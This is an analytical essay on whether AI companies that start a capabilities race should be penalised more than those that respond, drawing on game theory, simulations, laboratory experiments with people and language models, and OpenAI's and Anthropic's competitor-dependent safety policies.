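With several companies or states, those not harmed by a breach can also respond to it, if they agree on who deserves the response. Biologists study a similar problem under the name indirect reciprocity. Members of a population meet in changing pairs, one decides whether to give something up to help the other, and everyone learns what it did. *Indirect reciprocity with stochastic rules* (2023) describes a social norm in this setting as an assessment rule, which determines reputations from actions, and an action rule, which determines actions from reputations.

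Ohtsuki and Iwasa (2004), in *How should we define goodness?*, looked for the norms that keep cooperation stable. Reputations were either good or bad, and the judgement of an action could depend on the action itself and on the reputations of the party that took it and the party it affected. That allows 256 assessment rules and 16 action rules, or 4,096 combinations. Eight of them, now called the leading eight, keep cooperation stable, and cooperation becomes complete as mistakes become rare.

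Ohtsuki and Iwasa's 2006 analysis found that the eight norms share several rules. A party earns a good name by helping someone with a good name, and a bad name by refusing to. A party with a good name keeps it when refusing to help someone with a bad name. The norms differ on three other judgements, such as whether it is good or bad to help a party with a bad name. Each judgement has two possible answers, which gives eight combinations.

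No norm that judges an action without regard to whom it affects keeps cooperation stable. If every refusal to help damages a party's reputation, refusing a bad party does as much damage as refusing a good one, and helping either requires the same sacrifice. A party that finds it worthwhile to help good parties will therefore help bad ones too, so a bad reputation has no consequences and nobody has a reason to protect a good one. *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise* (2025) works out the full set of stable norms when actions or judgements can go wrong, including the leading eight.

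This is probably the closest that theory comes to supporting an unequal penalty. A uniform penalty resembles a norm that condemns every refusal, and an initiator-only penalty resembles one of the leading eight norms. But refusing to help a wrongdoer harms only the wrongdoer, whereas a company that races in response also endangers bystanders. The argument applies better to responses such as refusing to sell chips to the initiator.

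The original result also assumes that everyone agrees on each party's reputation. When people form their own opinions from incomplete information, small disagreements can spread until a population splits into hostile groups. *Quantitative social norms favor the evolution of cooperation*, from the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, reports that finer reputation scores help. Under four norms that use them, a population is more likely to recover from disagreements and recovers faster, though a scale that is too fine works less well. A regulator could similarly keep a graded record of each company's breaches, so that one disputed finding would not ruin a careful company's reputation.

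### Making punishment worth carrying out

The economist Dilip Abreu worked out in the 1980s how to make punishments credible in repeated games. Abreu's penal codes specify a separate punishment for each party, which begins when that party departs from the agreed course of action. Refusing to help punish another party also counts as a departure. A punisher may lose money in the short run, but must not end up worse off than if it had refused and been punished itself.

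A uniform penalty on racing breaks this condition when it exceeds what the responder gains by responding, and a lighter penalty for responders restores it. But copying a penal code completely would be a bad idea, because if racing were the agreed punishment, the code would require punishing a company that stayed at the safe pace after its rival had left it. The leading eight are a better model in this respect, since a norm can excuse retaliation without requiring it.

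### Fudenberg and Koh's model

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* models retaliation in a continuing AI race. Each of two companies chooses a development speed between 0 and 1 at every moment, and its capability is the sum of its past speeds, so a year at full speed adds 1. The safety threshold described in the previous section rises by g a year. While the more capable company is above the threshold, the hazard (the yearly rate of disaster) stays level or rises as the gap widens. A disaster permanently ends both companies' profits. Until then, a company's profit grows at a rate α for each unit of its own capability and shrinks at a smaller rate β for each unit of its rival's.

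With illustrative values of g = 0.5, α = 0.2 and β = 0.1, safety advances at half of full speed. A year of full-speed work raises a company's profit by about 20% and lowers its rival's by about 10%.

Fudenberg and Koh compare two patterns of behaviour. In the racing profile, both companies always develop at full speed. In the pacing profile, the equilibrium described earlier, the leader may race for a while but then pauses while the other company catches up. Once they are level and at the threshold, both advance at speed g. Which profile can last depends on the effective hazard. This is the constant hazard that would make racing from the threshold worth as much as it is under the actual hazard, which may rise.

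The lower of two cutoffs is (1 − g)(α − β), or 0.05 a year. This is the difference between how fast profits grow when both companies race (0.10 a year) and when both pace (0.05 a year). If the effective hazard is below 0.05, both companies expect more profit from racing together than from pacing together, so the threat of a race deters neither of them and permanent pacing is impossible. This result depends on companies counting only their own lost profits from a disaster. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to support if companies also counted society's losses.

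The upper cutoff is (1 − g)α, or 0.10. A leader that slows to the threshold while its rival races gives up 0.10 of growth a year and avoids the hazard for as long as it stays ahead. If the effective hazard is above 0.10, the leader gains by slowing down for a while even if the rival never slows, so the racing profile is no longer an equilibrium.

Between 0.05 and 0.10, both profiles are equilibria. Both companies prefer pacing, but neither can bring it about alone. In an example with different parameters, a leader that slows down against a rival committed to racing gets 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit, about 1.5% less than the 0.3448 it would get by racing at once. A company in that position could therefore test whether its rival will follow at little cost.

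If safety advanced faster, at g = 0.75, both cutoffs would fall by half. But the pacing profile doesn't lead to pacing from every starting point. If capabilities are already far above the threshold, the companies race, because waiting for safety would mean giving up too much growth and facing the hazard while they wait.

The pacing profile resembles contrite tit-for-tat. When one company gets slightly ahead, the other can speed up without committing an offence, and the leader waits for it. Fudenberg and Koh also prove that a grim trigger, in which any departure from pacing leads to permanent racing, can sustain pacing if and only if the companies do at least as well by pacing as by racing. In their main model, the pacing profile requires the same condition. So when companies see each other's moves immediately, the harsher threat sustains pacing in no more cases than the forgiving one.

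### How long a breach can stay hidden

The second version of the model adds a lag between developing a system and deploying it. A company that abandons pacing can work at full speed for the whole lag before its rival reacts. With a lag of one year, it builds a lead worth half a year of full-speed work. The rival cannot close the gap, because both companies then work at the same top speed. While the race lasts, the company that abandoned pacing earns about 5% more profit than it would in an even race, and its rival earns about 10% less.

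Proposition 4 of the paper gives exact conditions for the three levels of risk described earlier. With the values used here:

- If the effective hazard is below 0.05, no lag is short enough to make pacing possible.
- If it is at least 0.05, and the actual hazard never reaches 0.10 however far capabilities get ahead of safety, pacing can last if the lag is no longer than some maximum.
- If the effective hazard is 0.10 or more, pacing can last at any lag.

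The proposition doesn't fully settle the case where the effective hazard is between 0.05 and 0.10 but the actual hazard eventually reaches 0.10 or more. A long enough lag can still rule out pacing in that case, but the proof doesn't show that a short lag permits pacing.

The table gives the maximum lag, calculated from the published formula, when the hazard is constant above the threshold and the companies discount future profits by 20% a year.

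| Hazard per year | Longest lag at which pacing can last |
|---|---|
| 0.04 | None |
| 0.06 | 1.4 years |
| 0.07 | 3.2 years |
| 0.08 | 5.6 years |
| 0.09 | 9.8 years |
| 0.10 or more | Any |

Less patient companies need faster detection. With a discount rate of 40%, the maximum lag at a hazard of 0.06 falls from 1.4 years to about seven months. Anything that reveals internal progress before deployment shortens the lag. Fudenberg and Koh give the example of an outside evaluator embedded in the company.

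Mutual racing from an even start remains a Nash equilibrium in this version, even with quick detection or a high hazard, because a company that slows down while its rival races falls behind without reducing the danger, as in RAND's one-shot model. The second version also treats only deployed systems as dangerous, so it leaves out accidents with models that a company uses internally.

### Where retaliation fails

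In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a lead raises profits but never settles the contest, so the rival always has time to respond. If one deployment can be decisive, as in the model of Abraham and colleagues, the true maximum lags are much shorter than those in the table. For example, a threat to respond within 1.4 years does little to deter an initiator that may have AGI in one year.

Carrying out the threat is also dangerous. With a constant hazard of 0.06, permanent racing brings a 26% chance of disaster within five years and 45% within ten. Companies in the model don't make mistakes, so this punishment never has to happen. Real companies do make mistakes, and a grim trigger would impose these risks on everyone because of an accident. The paper uses the grim trigger to sustain pacing at intermediate hazards when there is a lag, and does not examine a forgiving alternative for that case. A contrite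 version would require the company at fault to stop until its rival caught up. It would also require both companies to agree on who was at fault, which is harder when each sees the other's work only after a lag.

Retaliation can also enforce a dangerous agreement. Fudenberg and Koh show that sufficiently patient companies can earn more by taking turns, with one racing while the other waits, than by pacing. The threat of permanent racing keeps each company to its turn, but their capabilities exceed the safety threshold and expose everyone to disaster. Even when companies can enforce their own agreement, somebody else therefore still needs to set its limit on capabilities.

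### What an outside penalty adds

In the same model, mutual racing is the worst outcome a company's rival can credibly threaten, as long as the hazard never exceeds 0.10. Only someone outside the race can create a stronger deterrent to starting it. The figures below are new calculations using the table's values, with penalties measured in months of a company's current profit.

With a hazard of 0.06 and a three-year lag, retaliation narrowly fails to sustain pacing because it comes too late. Adding a penalty of about five months' profit on the initiator, payable when the breach becomes visible, would be enough to sustain it. If the rival never responded, the penalty would have to be about 29 months' profit. With a hazard of 0.04, retaliation fails at any speed because the companies would rather race. Even then, with a one-year lag, a penalty of about ten months' profit would deter a company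 from starting a race.

In the three-year case, the penalty can be the same for both companies. The responder gains about 29 months' profit by responding, so a penalty of five months' profit would not deter it. Leniency towards the responder is useful only when it has little to gain or the penalty is large, as in the examples where a moderate uniform fine backfired. All these figures assume that companies respond when doing so is profitable, which only experiments and experience can test.

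A regulator can also publish a finding about who broke the limit, which retaliation alone cannot provide. Contrite tit-for-tat and the leading eight both depend on the parties agreeing about each other's standing, and companies that distrust each other will often disagree. If both accepted the finding, the company at fault would know that it should pause, and its rival would know when to stop responding. The regulator has to decide quickly. If companies respond to each other every six months and the regulator takes two years, they will have had four chances to retaliate before they learn who was entitled to.

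## Simulations and experiments on punishment and response in races

Most of the results on repeated races assume that each company works out its best reply and follows it. Evolutionary game theory, which Boerlijst and colleagues used in their simulations of contrition, assumes only that successful strategies spread, for example because players copy whoever is doing well. Han, Pereira and colleagues applied this method to AI races in *To regulate or not* (2019). Later studies added punishments and pledges to their model, and two papers from 2026 report how people and language models play a version of it.

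### A race between imitators

In the model, two developers compete to complete W steps of development. A safe developer completes one step per round and pays a cost c for precautions. An unsafe one pays nothing and completes s steps per round, where s > 1. In each round the two share a small income b in proportion to their speeds. The first to finish wins a large prize B, which they split if they finish together. A developer that is unsafe in every round has a probability p of a disaster that wipes out everything it has earned, and the probability is proportionately lower for one that is unsafe in only some rounds.

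For short races, Han and colleagues use a population of 100 players, with W = 100, s = 1.5, B = 10,000, b = 4 and c = 1. The prize is then worth 100 per step, so each round's income and costs hardly matter. The table omits them and shows a developer's average payoff per round at four levels of risk.

| This developer | Its rival | p = 20% | p = 60% | p = 70% | p = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| safe | safe | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
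| unsafe | safe | 120 | 60 | 45 | 15 |
| safe | unsafe | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| unsafe | unsafe | 60 | 30 | 22.5 | 7.5 |

When the risk of disaster is 20%, two unsafe developers do better than two safe ones, because they finish in two-thirds the time and usually escape disaster. At 60%, each developer still gains by being unsafe whatever its rival does, but when both are unsafe, each gets a payoff of 30 instead of the 50 it would get if both were safe. At 90%, a developer does best to be safe if its rival is safe, and the simulated population settles on safe play.

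Han and colleagues derive two thresholds. Safe play is better for the developers as a group when p is above 1 − 1/s, which is 0.33 here. Safe strategies spread by imitation only when p is above 1 − 1/(3s), or 0.78. They call the range between these values the dilemma zone, where imitation leads players to an outcome that is worse for all of them.

Both games from the first section occur in this zone. With the same payoffs, the race is a prisoner's dilemma up to a risk of 1 − 1/(2s), or 67%, and an assurance game above that. At 70%, nobody would race against a rival that was sure to hold. But a player who meets safe and unsafe rivals equally often averages 33.75 by racing and 25 by holding, so the population still drifts towards racing. Adding developers widens the dilemma zone until there is no zone left where safe play spreads, because a single unsafe developer is enough to beat all the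 safe ones.

The finding that unsafe play is sometimes collectively good is based only on the developers' average payoff, and an unsafe developer loses only its own winnings in a disaster. This is why, in the model, a one-in-three risk of disaster can be worth taking to go 50% faster. Han and colleagues get the same thresholds when the developers share the losses from a disaster, but they still leave out harm to people outside the race. Including it would shrink the range in which unsafe play is worthwhile, and might eliminate that range for a disaster on the scale that worries AI researchers.

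The model also includes a developer that plays tit-for-tat, copying its rival's last move. In a short race, the threat of being copied does not deter racing, because a developer that races from the start gains half a step in the first round. The copier then moves at the same speed, so it never closes the gap and loses the whole prize.

In a very long race, such as one of a million steps, the income from each round matters more than the prize, and copying can restrain the initiator. Han and colleagues also allow for inspection. In each round, inspectors may catch an unsafe developer, which then loses that round's income. This uniform penalty falls on copiers too. With no inspection, a developer facing an unsafe rival earns 0.6 a round by staying safe and 2 by copying. If inspectors catch unsafe developers half the time, it earns 1.8 by staying safe, since it takes the whole market whenever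 its rival is caught, and 1.5 by copying. By the published payoffs, copying stops being worthwhile when the chance of detection exceeds about 43%. In the simulations, too, copiers do better against a racer than developers that always stay safe when detection is unlikely, and worse when it is likely. A uniform penalty therefore does discourage copying, but by the time it does, inspection is strong enough to protect safe developers without copying.

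### Punishing and rewarding rivals

In *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020) let the players of the short race punish each other. A punisher always develops safely. If its rival was unsafe in the last round, the punisher gives up some of its own speed to slow the rival down, for example by reporting it to the authorities or refusing to share research with it.

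Punishment can work even when it hurts the punisher as much as the target. If each loses at least 1.5 steps a round, neither finishes, and punishers can compete with unsafe developers throughout the dilemma zone. If each loses one step, the punisher stops advancing and the racer advances half a step a round. The racer still wins, but it takes about 198 rounds instead of 67, so its average payoff falls. The model's payoffs imply that this lowers the risk at which imitation favours punishers over racers from 0.78 to about 0.60. In more familiar social dilemmas, according to Han and colleagues, punishment promotes cooperation only if it hurts the punisher much less than the target.

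Punishers that can slow their rivals a lot while losing little speed themselves win races, so others imitate them even when the risk is low and all the developers would earn more by being unsafe. Han and colleagues call this over-regulation. Rewards avoid this problem. Rewarders, like punishers, always develop safely, but they give up some speed to help safe rivals go faster. They can displace unsafe developers, but they stay rare because ordinary safe developers accept their help without returning it and then replace them. Within the dilemma zone, punishment usually reduces unsafe play more than reward does, except when rewarding slows the rewarder considerably but speeds up the recipient much more. Han and colleagues therefore prefer rewards when nobody knows how dangerous a technology is, and punishment when the danger is clearly high.

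The over-regulation result calls for the same caution as before, because it counts only the developers' losses. The more useful result for a penalty on racing is that a developer can punish a rival for racing without joining the race. The punisher makes its rival's haste less profitable without cutting its own safety, so bystanders face less danger than they would if it raced too.

These punishers act against anyone who was unsafe in the last round, regardless of who was unsafe first. The simulations with punishers also leave out the developer that copies its rival. Every unsafe player in them is unsafe from the start, so a rule that was more lenient towards those responding to a rival would protect no one.

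### Punishing broken pledges

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models a way to avoid over-regulation by punishing only developers that break a promise. Before a race, each developer can offer to commit to safe development, which slightly reduces its payoff. The agreement takes effect only if both accept. If a developer accepts and then develops unsafely, its partner or an institution outside the race can punish it by slowing it down. A developer that refuses to commit faces no punishment for developing unsafely.

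The simulated players choose among five strategies:

- make the pledge and keep it, without punishing those who break it;
- make the pledge, keep it, and punish a partner who breaks it;
- make the pledge and break it;
- refuse the pledge and develop unsafely;
- refuse the pledge but develop safely anyway.

If an institution does the punishing, the second strategy drops out.

Han and colleagues conclude that pledges backed by punishment give good results at every level of risk in a short race. When the risk is low, such pledges avoid over-regulation, and in the dilemma zone they reduce unsafe play more than punishment alone does. The payoffs in the earlier table may explain why. In the main version of the model, developers willing to pledge become unsafe if their rival refuses. At a risk of 60%, two developers that keep a pledge get 50 each, minus the cost of the pledge, while a developer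 that refuses faces an unsafe rival and gets 30. At a risk of 20%, keeping the pledge still brings 50 before its cost, but two unsafe developers get 60 each, so neither wants to sign. Developers therefore have a reason to commit when safety is in their joint interest, as long as punishment deters false promises. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the researchers report similar safety outcomes when willing developers stay safe even after a refusal.

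A penalty for breaking a pledge is different from a penalty for starting a race, as three cases show.

| What happened | Who pays if every unsafe developer does | Who pays for breaking a pledge | Who pays under an initiator-only penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A races first after refusing the pledge | A | Nobody | A |
| A races first after making the pledge, and B holds | A | A | A |
| Both pledge, A races first and B responds | A and B | A and B | A |

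The last column assumes a published limit that applies to every company, as in the second section. The pledge rule, by contrast, can leave the most dangerous developer unpunished if it was honest about its plans. It also penalises B for breaking its word even if A broke the agreement first, unless the agreement says that one breach releases the other side. The model doesn't cover this case, because its honest developers never respond to a breach by racing.

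In the main version, a pledger can also become the initiator when its rival refuses to sign, because it then races from the first round even if the rival intends to be safe. The rival might have refused because it disliked the terms or the inspectors, and the pledger would still have started a race in response. A law could combine the two rules by making the limit binding on everyone and reducing the penalty for a company that exceeded it only after another had.

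### People in a laboratory race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) studied how people play a technology race, rather than simulating players with preset strategies. They recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished, and based their main analysis on 338 participants in 172 pairs. Each participant played a company and saw both companies' past moves and progress.

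In every round, the two players chose at the same time between a safe move of one step and an unsafe move of 1.5 steps. Each earned 1 unit if both were safe and 2 if both were unsafe. If only one was unsafe, that player earned 2.4 and the other 0.6. The game lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after the fifth and each later round. The player who had gone further won 100 units, worth £2. Only the winner could suffer a setback, which meant losing everything. The probability of a setback was the maximum risk (10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group) multiplied by the share of rounds in which the winner had been unsafe.

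If both players were always safe, each could expect 59 units. If both were always unsafe, each could expect 61 units at a maximum risk of 10%, 27 at 60% and 7 at 90%. Even so, from the second round on, participants made the unsafe move 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% of the time at both 60% and 90%. One reason may be that making just a few unsafe moves was very profitable. In a nine-round game at the highest maximum risk, a player who was unsafe once against a rival who was always safe would win the prize with only a 10% chance of losing it.

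The researchers registered their hypotheses before collecting the data, and the results supported none of them. People were not safer at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%, and their willingness to gamble, measured in a separate task beforehand, did not predict how often they were unsafe. The researchers later added the 10% group, whose members were unsafe more often than the others in a simple comparison. That difference was no longer significant once the analysis accounted for players' backgrounds, which varied between the groups. About 69% of the 10% group came from South Africa, compared with 23% of the 60% group.

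The best-known findings come from an exploratory analysis the researchers ran after these null results. Participants were more likely to make an unsafe move if their opponent had just made one. In the fullest model the coefficient was 0.607 (p = 0.002), so the odds of an unsafe move were about 1.8 times as high. A player who would otherwise have been unsafe half the time would be unsafe about 65% of the time. This estimate applies to a player who had been safe in the previous round and was in about an average position in the race.

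The result is weaker in the type of statistical model that the researchers had registered. The coefficient there is 0.282, equivalent to an increase of only about a third in the odds, and its p-value of 0.057 is just above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance. That model accounts for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout the game, so part of the larger estimate may come from reckless players being paired together rather than from one responding to the other. Fernández Domingos and Han warn that the associations do not isolate the effect of a single move.

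The evidence that falling behind makes people unsafe is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just made safe moves, each step a player was ahead reduced their odds of making an unsafe move by about a quarter (coefficient −0.296, p = 0.048). Without a control for the player's first move, the coefficient shrinks to −0.238 and is not significant (p = 0.113). In simpler models, where position has the same effect in every situation, the coefficient is slightly positive. Even in the fullest model, the combined coefficients imply that players who had just made an unsafe move were a little more likely to make another if they were ahead.

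The main lesson for penalising racing is that many people seem to answer an unsafe move with one of their own. The experiment does not show that expecting this response deters anyone from starting a race. Its rules also meant that responding carried unusually little risk. A player half a step behind an opponent who kept racing could copy every move, earn 2 units a round instead of 0.6, and never face the setback, which only affected winners. In a real race, a company that copied a reckless rival would take on some of the danger itself and might impose more on everyone else.

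### Language models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse* (August 2026), Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues ran the same game with seven language models and compared 60 players' records from each model with 340 of the human records. They also trained a statistical model on each group to predict a player's next move from five facts, including the rival's last move, and measured how much its predictions relied on each fact.

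| Player | Unsafe moves in the first five rounds | Share of predictive weight on the rival's last move |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% | 4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% | 51% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% | 43% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% | 7% |
| Humans | 56% | 48% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 73% | 15% |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite | 73–83% | 34% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 83% | 7% |

GPT-5.4-nano was unsafe about as often as the humans, but its rival's last move was a poor predictor of its next move. Claude Sonnet 5 was unsafe much less often than the humans, but its rival's last move predicted its behaviour about as well as it did theirs. The figure for Claude Opus 5 is misleading. It was almost always unsafe when the maximum risk was low and almost never when it was high. Both players in a game faced the same risk and behaved alike, so the rival's last move only indicated the risk level.

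Each model also played more uniformly than people did. Pham and colleagues sorted the records into eleven common patterns of play, all of which occurred among the humans. Three patterns covered 95% of GPT-5-nano's records, and two covered nearly all the records of the two Claude models. Both of the Claude models' patterns began with a safe move by each side.

Small changes to the instructions could matter more than the game itself. The prompt described the attitude to risk of the company's executive, and changing that description from the most cautious to the boldest raised unsafe play by 50.5 to 98.3 percentage points. The researchers also tested whether a smaller model outside the seven, Qwen2.5-7B, could follow the game. It correctly answered 97.4% of questions about the rules, but only 22.2% of those that required updating the state of the race and 16.7% of those about expected payoffs.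 The seven models may have followed the game better, but a regulator that tested a penalty on simulated companies of this kind could get opposite answers by changing the model or a sentence in the prompt.

### An experiment on unequal penalties

None of these simulations and experiments penalises initiators more than responders. The two-company example used earlier to calculate penalties would be a suitable test. If both players hold, each gets 3. If A races and B holds, A gets 6 and B gets 0. If B responds, A gets 4 and B gets 1. Participants would play for money, and the experimenters would assign each pair at random to one of three rules.

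| Rule | Predicted outcome if both players maximise their payoffs |
|---|---|
| No fine | A starts and B responds |
| Fine of 2 for anyone who races | A races alone |
| Fine of 2 for the initiator only | Both hold |

Real people may not behave like this. B might respond out of anger under the uniform fine, despite losing 1 by doing so, or hold back out of caution or forgiveness under the initiator-only fine, despite gaining 1 by responding. Under either rule, starting benefits A only if B responds less than half the time. The uniform fine therefore works as well as the initiator-only fine if most people will retaliate at a loss, and neither works if most will not retaliate even at a profit. In the experiments on common funds mentioned earlier, people punished less when their targets could hit back, which suggests that people do consider what they could lose by retaliating.

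The experimenters would also need to measure harm to outsiders, not just count races. An initiator-only fine can reduce the number of races and still increase the total risk, because each race has more racers. To measure the harm, the experimenters could set aside a charity donation for each pair and give every player who races an independent 10% chance of destroying it.

Three variations would test other parts of the argument. To separate fear from temptation, the experimenters could compare games in which both players can start with games in which only A can. If A races less often when B can't start, some of the racing comes from fear, and leniency towards responders might reduce it by making it safer to wait. To measure responses properly, the experimenters could have a computer occasionally change a safe move to an unsafe one, after warning everyone that this might happen. Chance would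 then decide which players faced an unsafe move, which avoids the main weakness in the analysis by Fernández Domingos and Han. Finally, the referee could name the wrong initiator in 20% or 40% of contested races. According to the earlier calculations, the unequal fine of 2 would still work at both error rates, but a larger fine of 2.7 would fail at 40%.

Such a study would need about 170 pairs under each rule to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 50% to 35% in the share of A players who start. That is roughly the number of pairs Fernández Domingos and Han had in their whole experiment. Participants would still be playing for a few pounds against strangers. A smaller version with people who plan product launches could show whether they retaliate more coolly and whether they look for ways to make a rival go first.

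## Safety policies that relax when a rival moves first

Some AI companies already have voluntary safety policies that list the precautions they will take as their models become more dangerous, and what they may do differently if a competitor is less careful. Such a clause is only half of an unequal penalty, because it is lenient towards a company that responds to a rival but does not penalise the company that moved first.

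In the earlier example of two companies whose starts were visible, the prospect of a response made racing less profitable for A, but preventing the race also required a penalty.

### OpenAI and a rival's release

In April 2025 OpenAI announced that it might adjust the requirements in its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, if another frontier developer (a company building the most advanced models) released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had changed and publicly acknowledge the adjustment. It would also have to judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the rival's.

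The clause requires an actual release by a rival, so it comes close to the definition of a responder adopted earlier. But OpenAI itself decides whether the rival's safeguards are comparable and how much extra risk is meaningful, and the announcement mentions no outside check. Fortune reported criticism of the clause that month. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argues that the framework as a whole "isn't much of a commitment" and specifies very little about how OpenAI will test its models. If the normal requirements are vague, a company may never need to invoke a clause that relaxes them.

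### Anthropic and the loss of a lead

Anthropic's written policy used to be stricter. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risks acceptable. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that, under the earlier policy, Anthropic would pause if it could not put those measures in place in time. Even then, the company had warned that it might revise key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones.

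In February 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) introduced an appendix of commitments that depend on competitors. The strictest of them concern "highly capable" models, meaning models that cross Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research. A model crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost. Anthropic also counts the threshold as met if AI capabilities improve twice as fast as they otherwise would, plausibly in large part because of automation. The July text, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), covers three situations:

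- If Anthropic has or will imminently have such a model, and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will, it will delay development and deployment until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This commitment ends when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, now or soon, can make a strong argument for safety, it will match or exceed their precautions, and delay until it can.
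- If one competitor adopts a much better precaution that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will try hard to match it, but will not necessarily delay anything.

The appendix does not require a delay when Anthropic is level with its rivals, or unsure of its lead, and at least one rival may be careless. Anthropic says it could still pause in that situation and would strongly consider it.

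City AM's *Anthropic ditches AI safety policy to keep up with OpenAI* described the change as permission to continue if a competitor has already released a similar system. The actual condition is looser and does not require a rival to have released anything. If Anthropic cannot tell who is ahead or how careful the others are, neither of its two commitments to delay applies. The policy therefore relaxes for a company that has lost its lead, even if nobody has broken a limit.

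| | OpenAI, April 2025 | Anthropic, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What relaxes the standard | A rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | Anthropic lacks a clear lead and lacks strong evidence that all relevant rivals are careful |
| Who judges | OpenAI | Anthropic's chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy; its board and Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve if comparisons with rivals play a major role |
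| What the company must publish | An acknowledgement of the adjustment | A risk report which, if it relies on such comparisons, also covers rivals' models and safeguards, the benefits of continuing, and Anthropic's efforts to encourage regulation |
| What remains | Safeguards "more protective", presumably than the rival's | Existing protections against helping people make chemical and biological weapons, and other plans that Anthropic expects to carry out whatever its rivals do |

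The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a separate body that helps choose Anthropic's directors. Requiring its approval makes it harder for managers to use competition as an excuse, but it gives competitors and the public no say.

A commitment that depends on a lead also limits how long the delay can last. Suppose Anthropic is four months ahead and considers a lead of less than two months insignificant. If its rivals keep working at the same speed, the commitment lapses after two months, whether or not Anthropic has solved the safety problem. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing equilibrium, the leader also lets its rival catch up, but afterwards both companies advance no faster than safety does. Anthropic's policy requires it to keep to that pace only if all the relevant rivals can show that they are careful too.

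### Who can tell that a threshold has been crossed

Events in November 2026 showed how hard these conditions are to judge. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed on 10 November, in a filing for its planned share sale, that it had met the automated-research threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress. A safety document dated the day before had said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Both statements can be true because the filing judged the company's research as a whole, not just that model.

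METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, had access to the unredacted version of Anthropic's August risk report. It calculated that the figures implied progress at 1.97 times the earlier rate, just short of a doubling, and thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking it had not. Anthropic also acknowledged in its filings that it had previously failed to identify a significant acceleration until after it happened.

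If judging one company from the inside is that hard, Anthropic will find it even harder to get "clear evidence" about its competitors. METR's later investigation of how AI was speeding up research covered only Anthropic, as The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes. Anthropic also withheld some of its forecasts, saying they could help other developers go faster. That is a sensible precaution, but if every company takes it, none can easily show that it has a lead or that its rivals are careful. Under Anthropic's policy, this uncertainty removes an obligation to delay.

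### How one exception leads to another

When one company relaxes its safety standard, another company can treat that as a reason to relax its own. Suppose, for illustration, that companies A, B and C each block 99% of dangerous requests to their models. B's policy lets it relax after a rival's release as long as it stays more protective than its least careful rival. Under C's policy, the only test is whether its own release would add much to the existing danger.

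| Step | A blocks | B blocks | C blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three hold | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| A releases a careless product | 80% | 99% | 99% |
| B relaxes but stays above A | 80% | 85% | 99% |
| C argues that anyone refused by its model could go to A | 80% | 85% | 70% |
| B relaxes again but stays above C | 80% | 75% | 70% |

B has kept to its rule, but C's release lowered B's minimum from 80% to 70%. A could now point to C as a reason to go even lower. If C had followed the same rule as B, both would have stayed above 80%. So a minimum that depends on rivals stops the decline only if every company has one.

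Even if each company aims to be safer than its weakest rival, standards can still fall when companies overestimate their own safeguards. For example, if each company aims to be one point better than its weakest rival but overestimates its own safeguards by three points, the lowest standard falls by two points each time another company responds.

A fixed minimum avoids both problems. If B had promised never to block less than 95%, the other companies' products would have made no difference. Anthropic's policy has something similar for one danger. Whatever other developers do, Anthropic plans to maintain or improve its existing protections against helping people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. For AI that can automate research, it says it "cannot unilaterally make guarantees" about safety. Anthropic can also lower the minimum itself, because its board can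 approve a change to the policy after consulting the trust, as long as the company publishes the new version by the date it takes effect.

OpenAI's condition that overall risk must not meaningfully increase could also stop the decline, depending on the starting point for the comparison. Suppose five companies each consider a 5% increase in the existing risk too small to matter. If each makes two such adjustments, and measures each one against the risk just before it, the total risk rises by 63% even though every adjustment meets the condition. Measuring every adjustment against the risk before the first breach would prevent this, but OpenAI's announcement does not specify a starting point. Anthropic's policy requires it to explain a decision to continue and to acknowledge the absolute level of risk, but not to show that the risk hasn't increased.

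The remaining safeguard is a duty to return to the old standard. If A withdrew its product or went back to blocking 99%, nothing in the example would make B and C follow. None of the four conditions in OpenAI's announcement requires a return either. Anthropic's promise to match careful competitors has a similar effect, but one careless competitor is enough to suspend it. If each of four rivals independently had a 90% chance of being able to make a strong case for safety, the chance that all four could would be only 66%.

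An expiry date would be simpler. A company could relax its safeguards for 90 days, for example, and then have to restore them unless it showed that the rival was still in breach. This would also limit how long the leniency lasts, which the chatbot releases of 2022 and 2023 showed to be necessary.

### Whether holding back helps the careless

Anthropic defends its new approach by arguing that the danger to society depends on what all developers do. If one paused to improve its safety measures while others continued without strong ones, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the careful one would lose the ability to do safety research. Anthropic adds that this situation has not arisen yet but is likely enough to prepare for.

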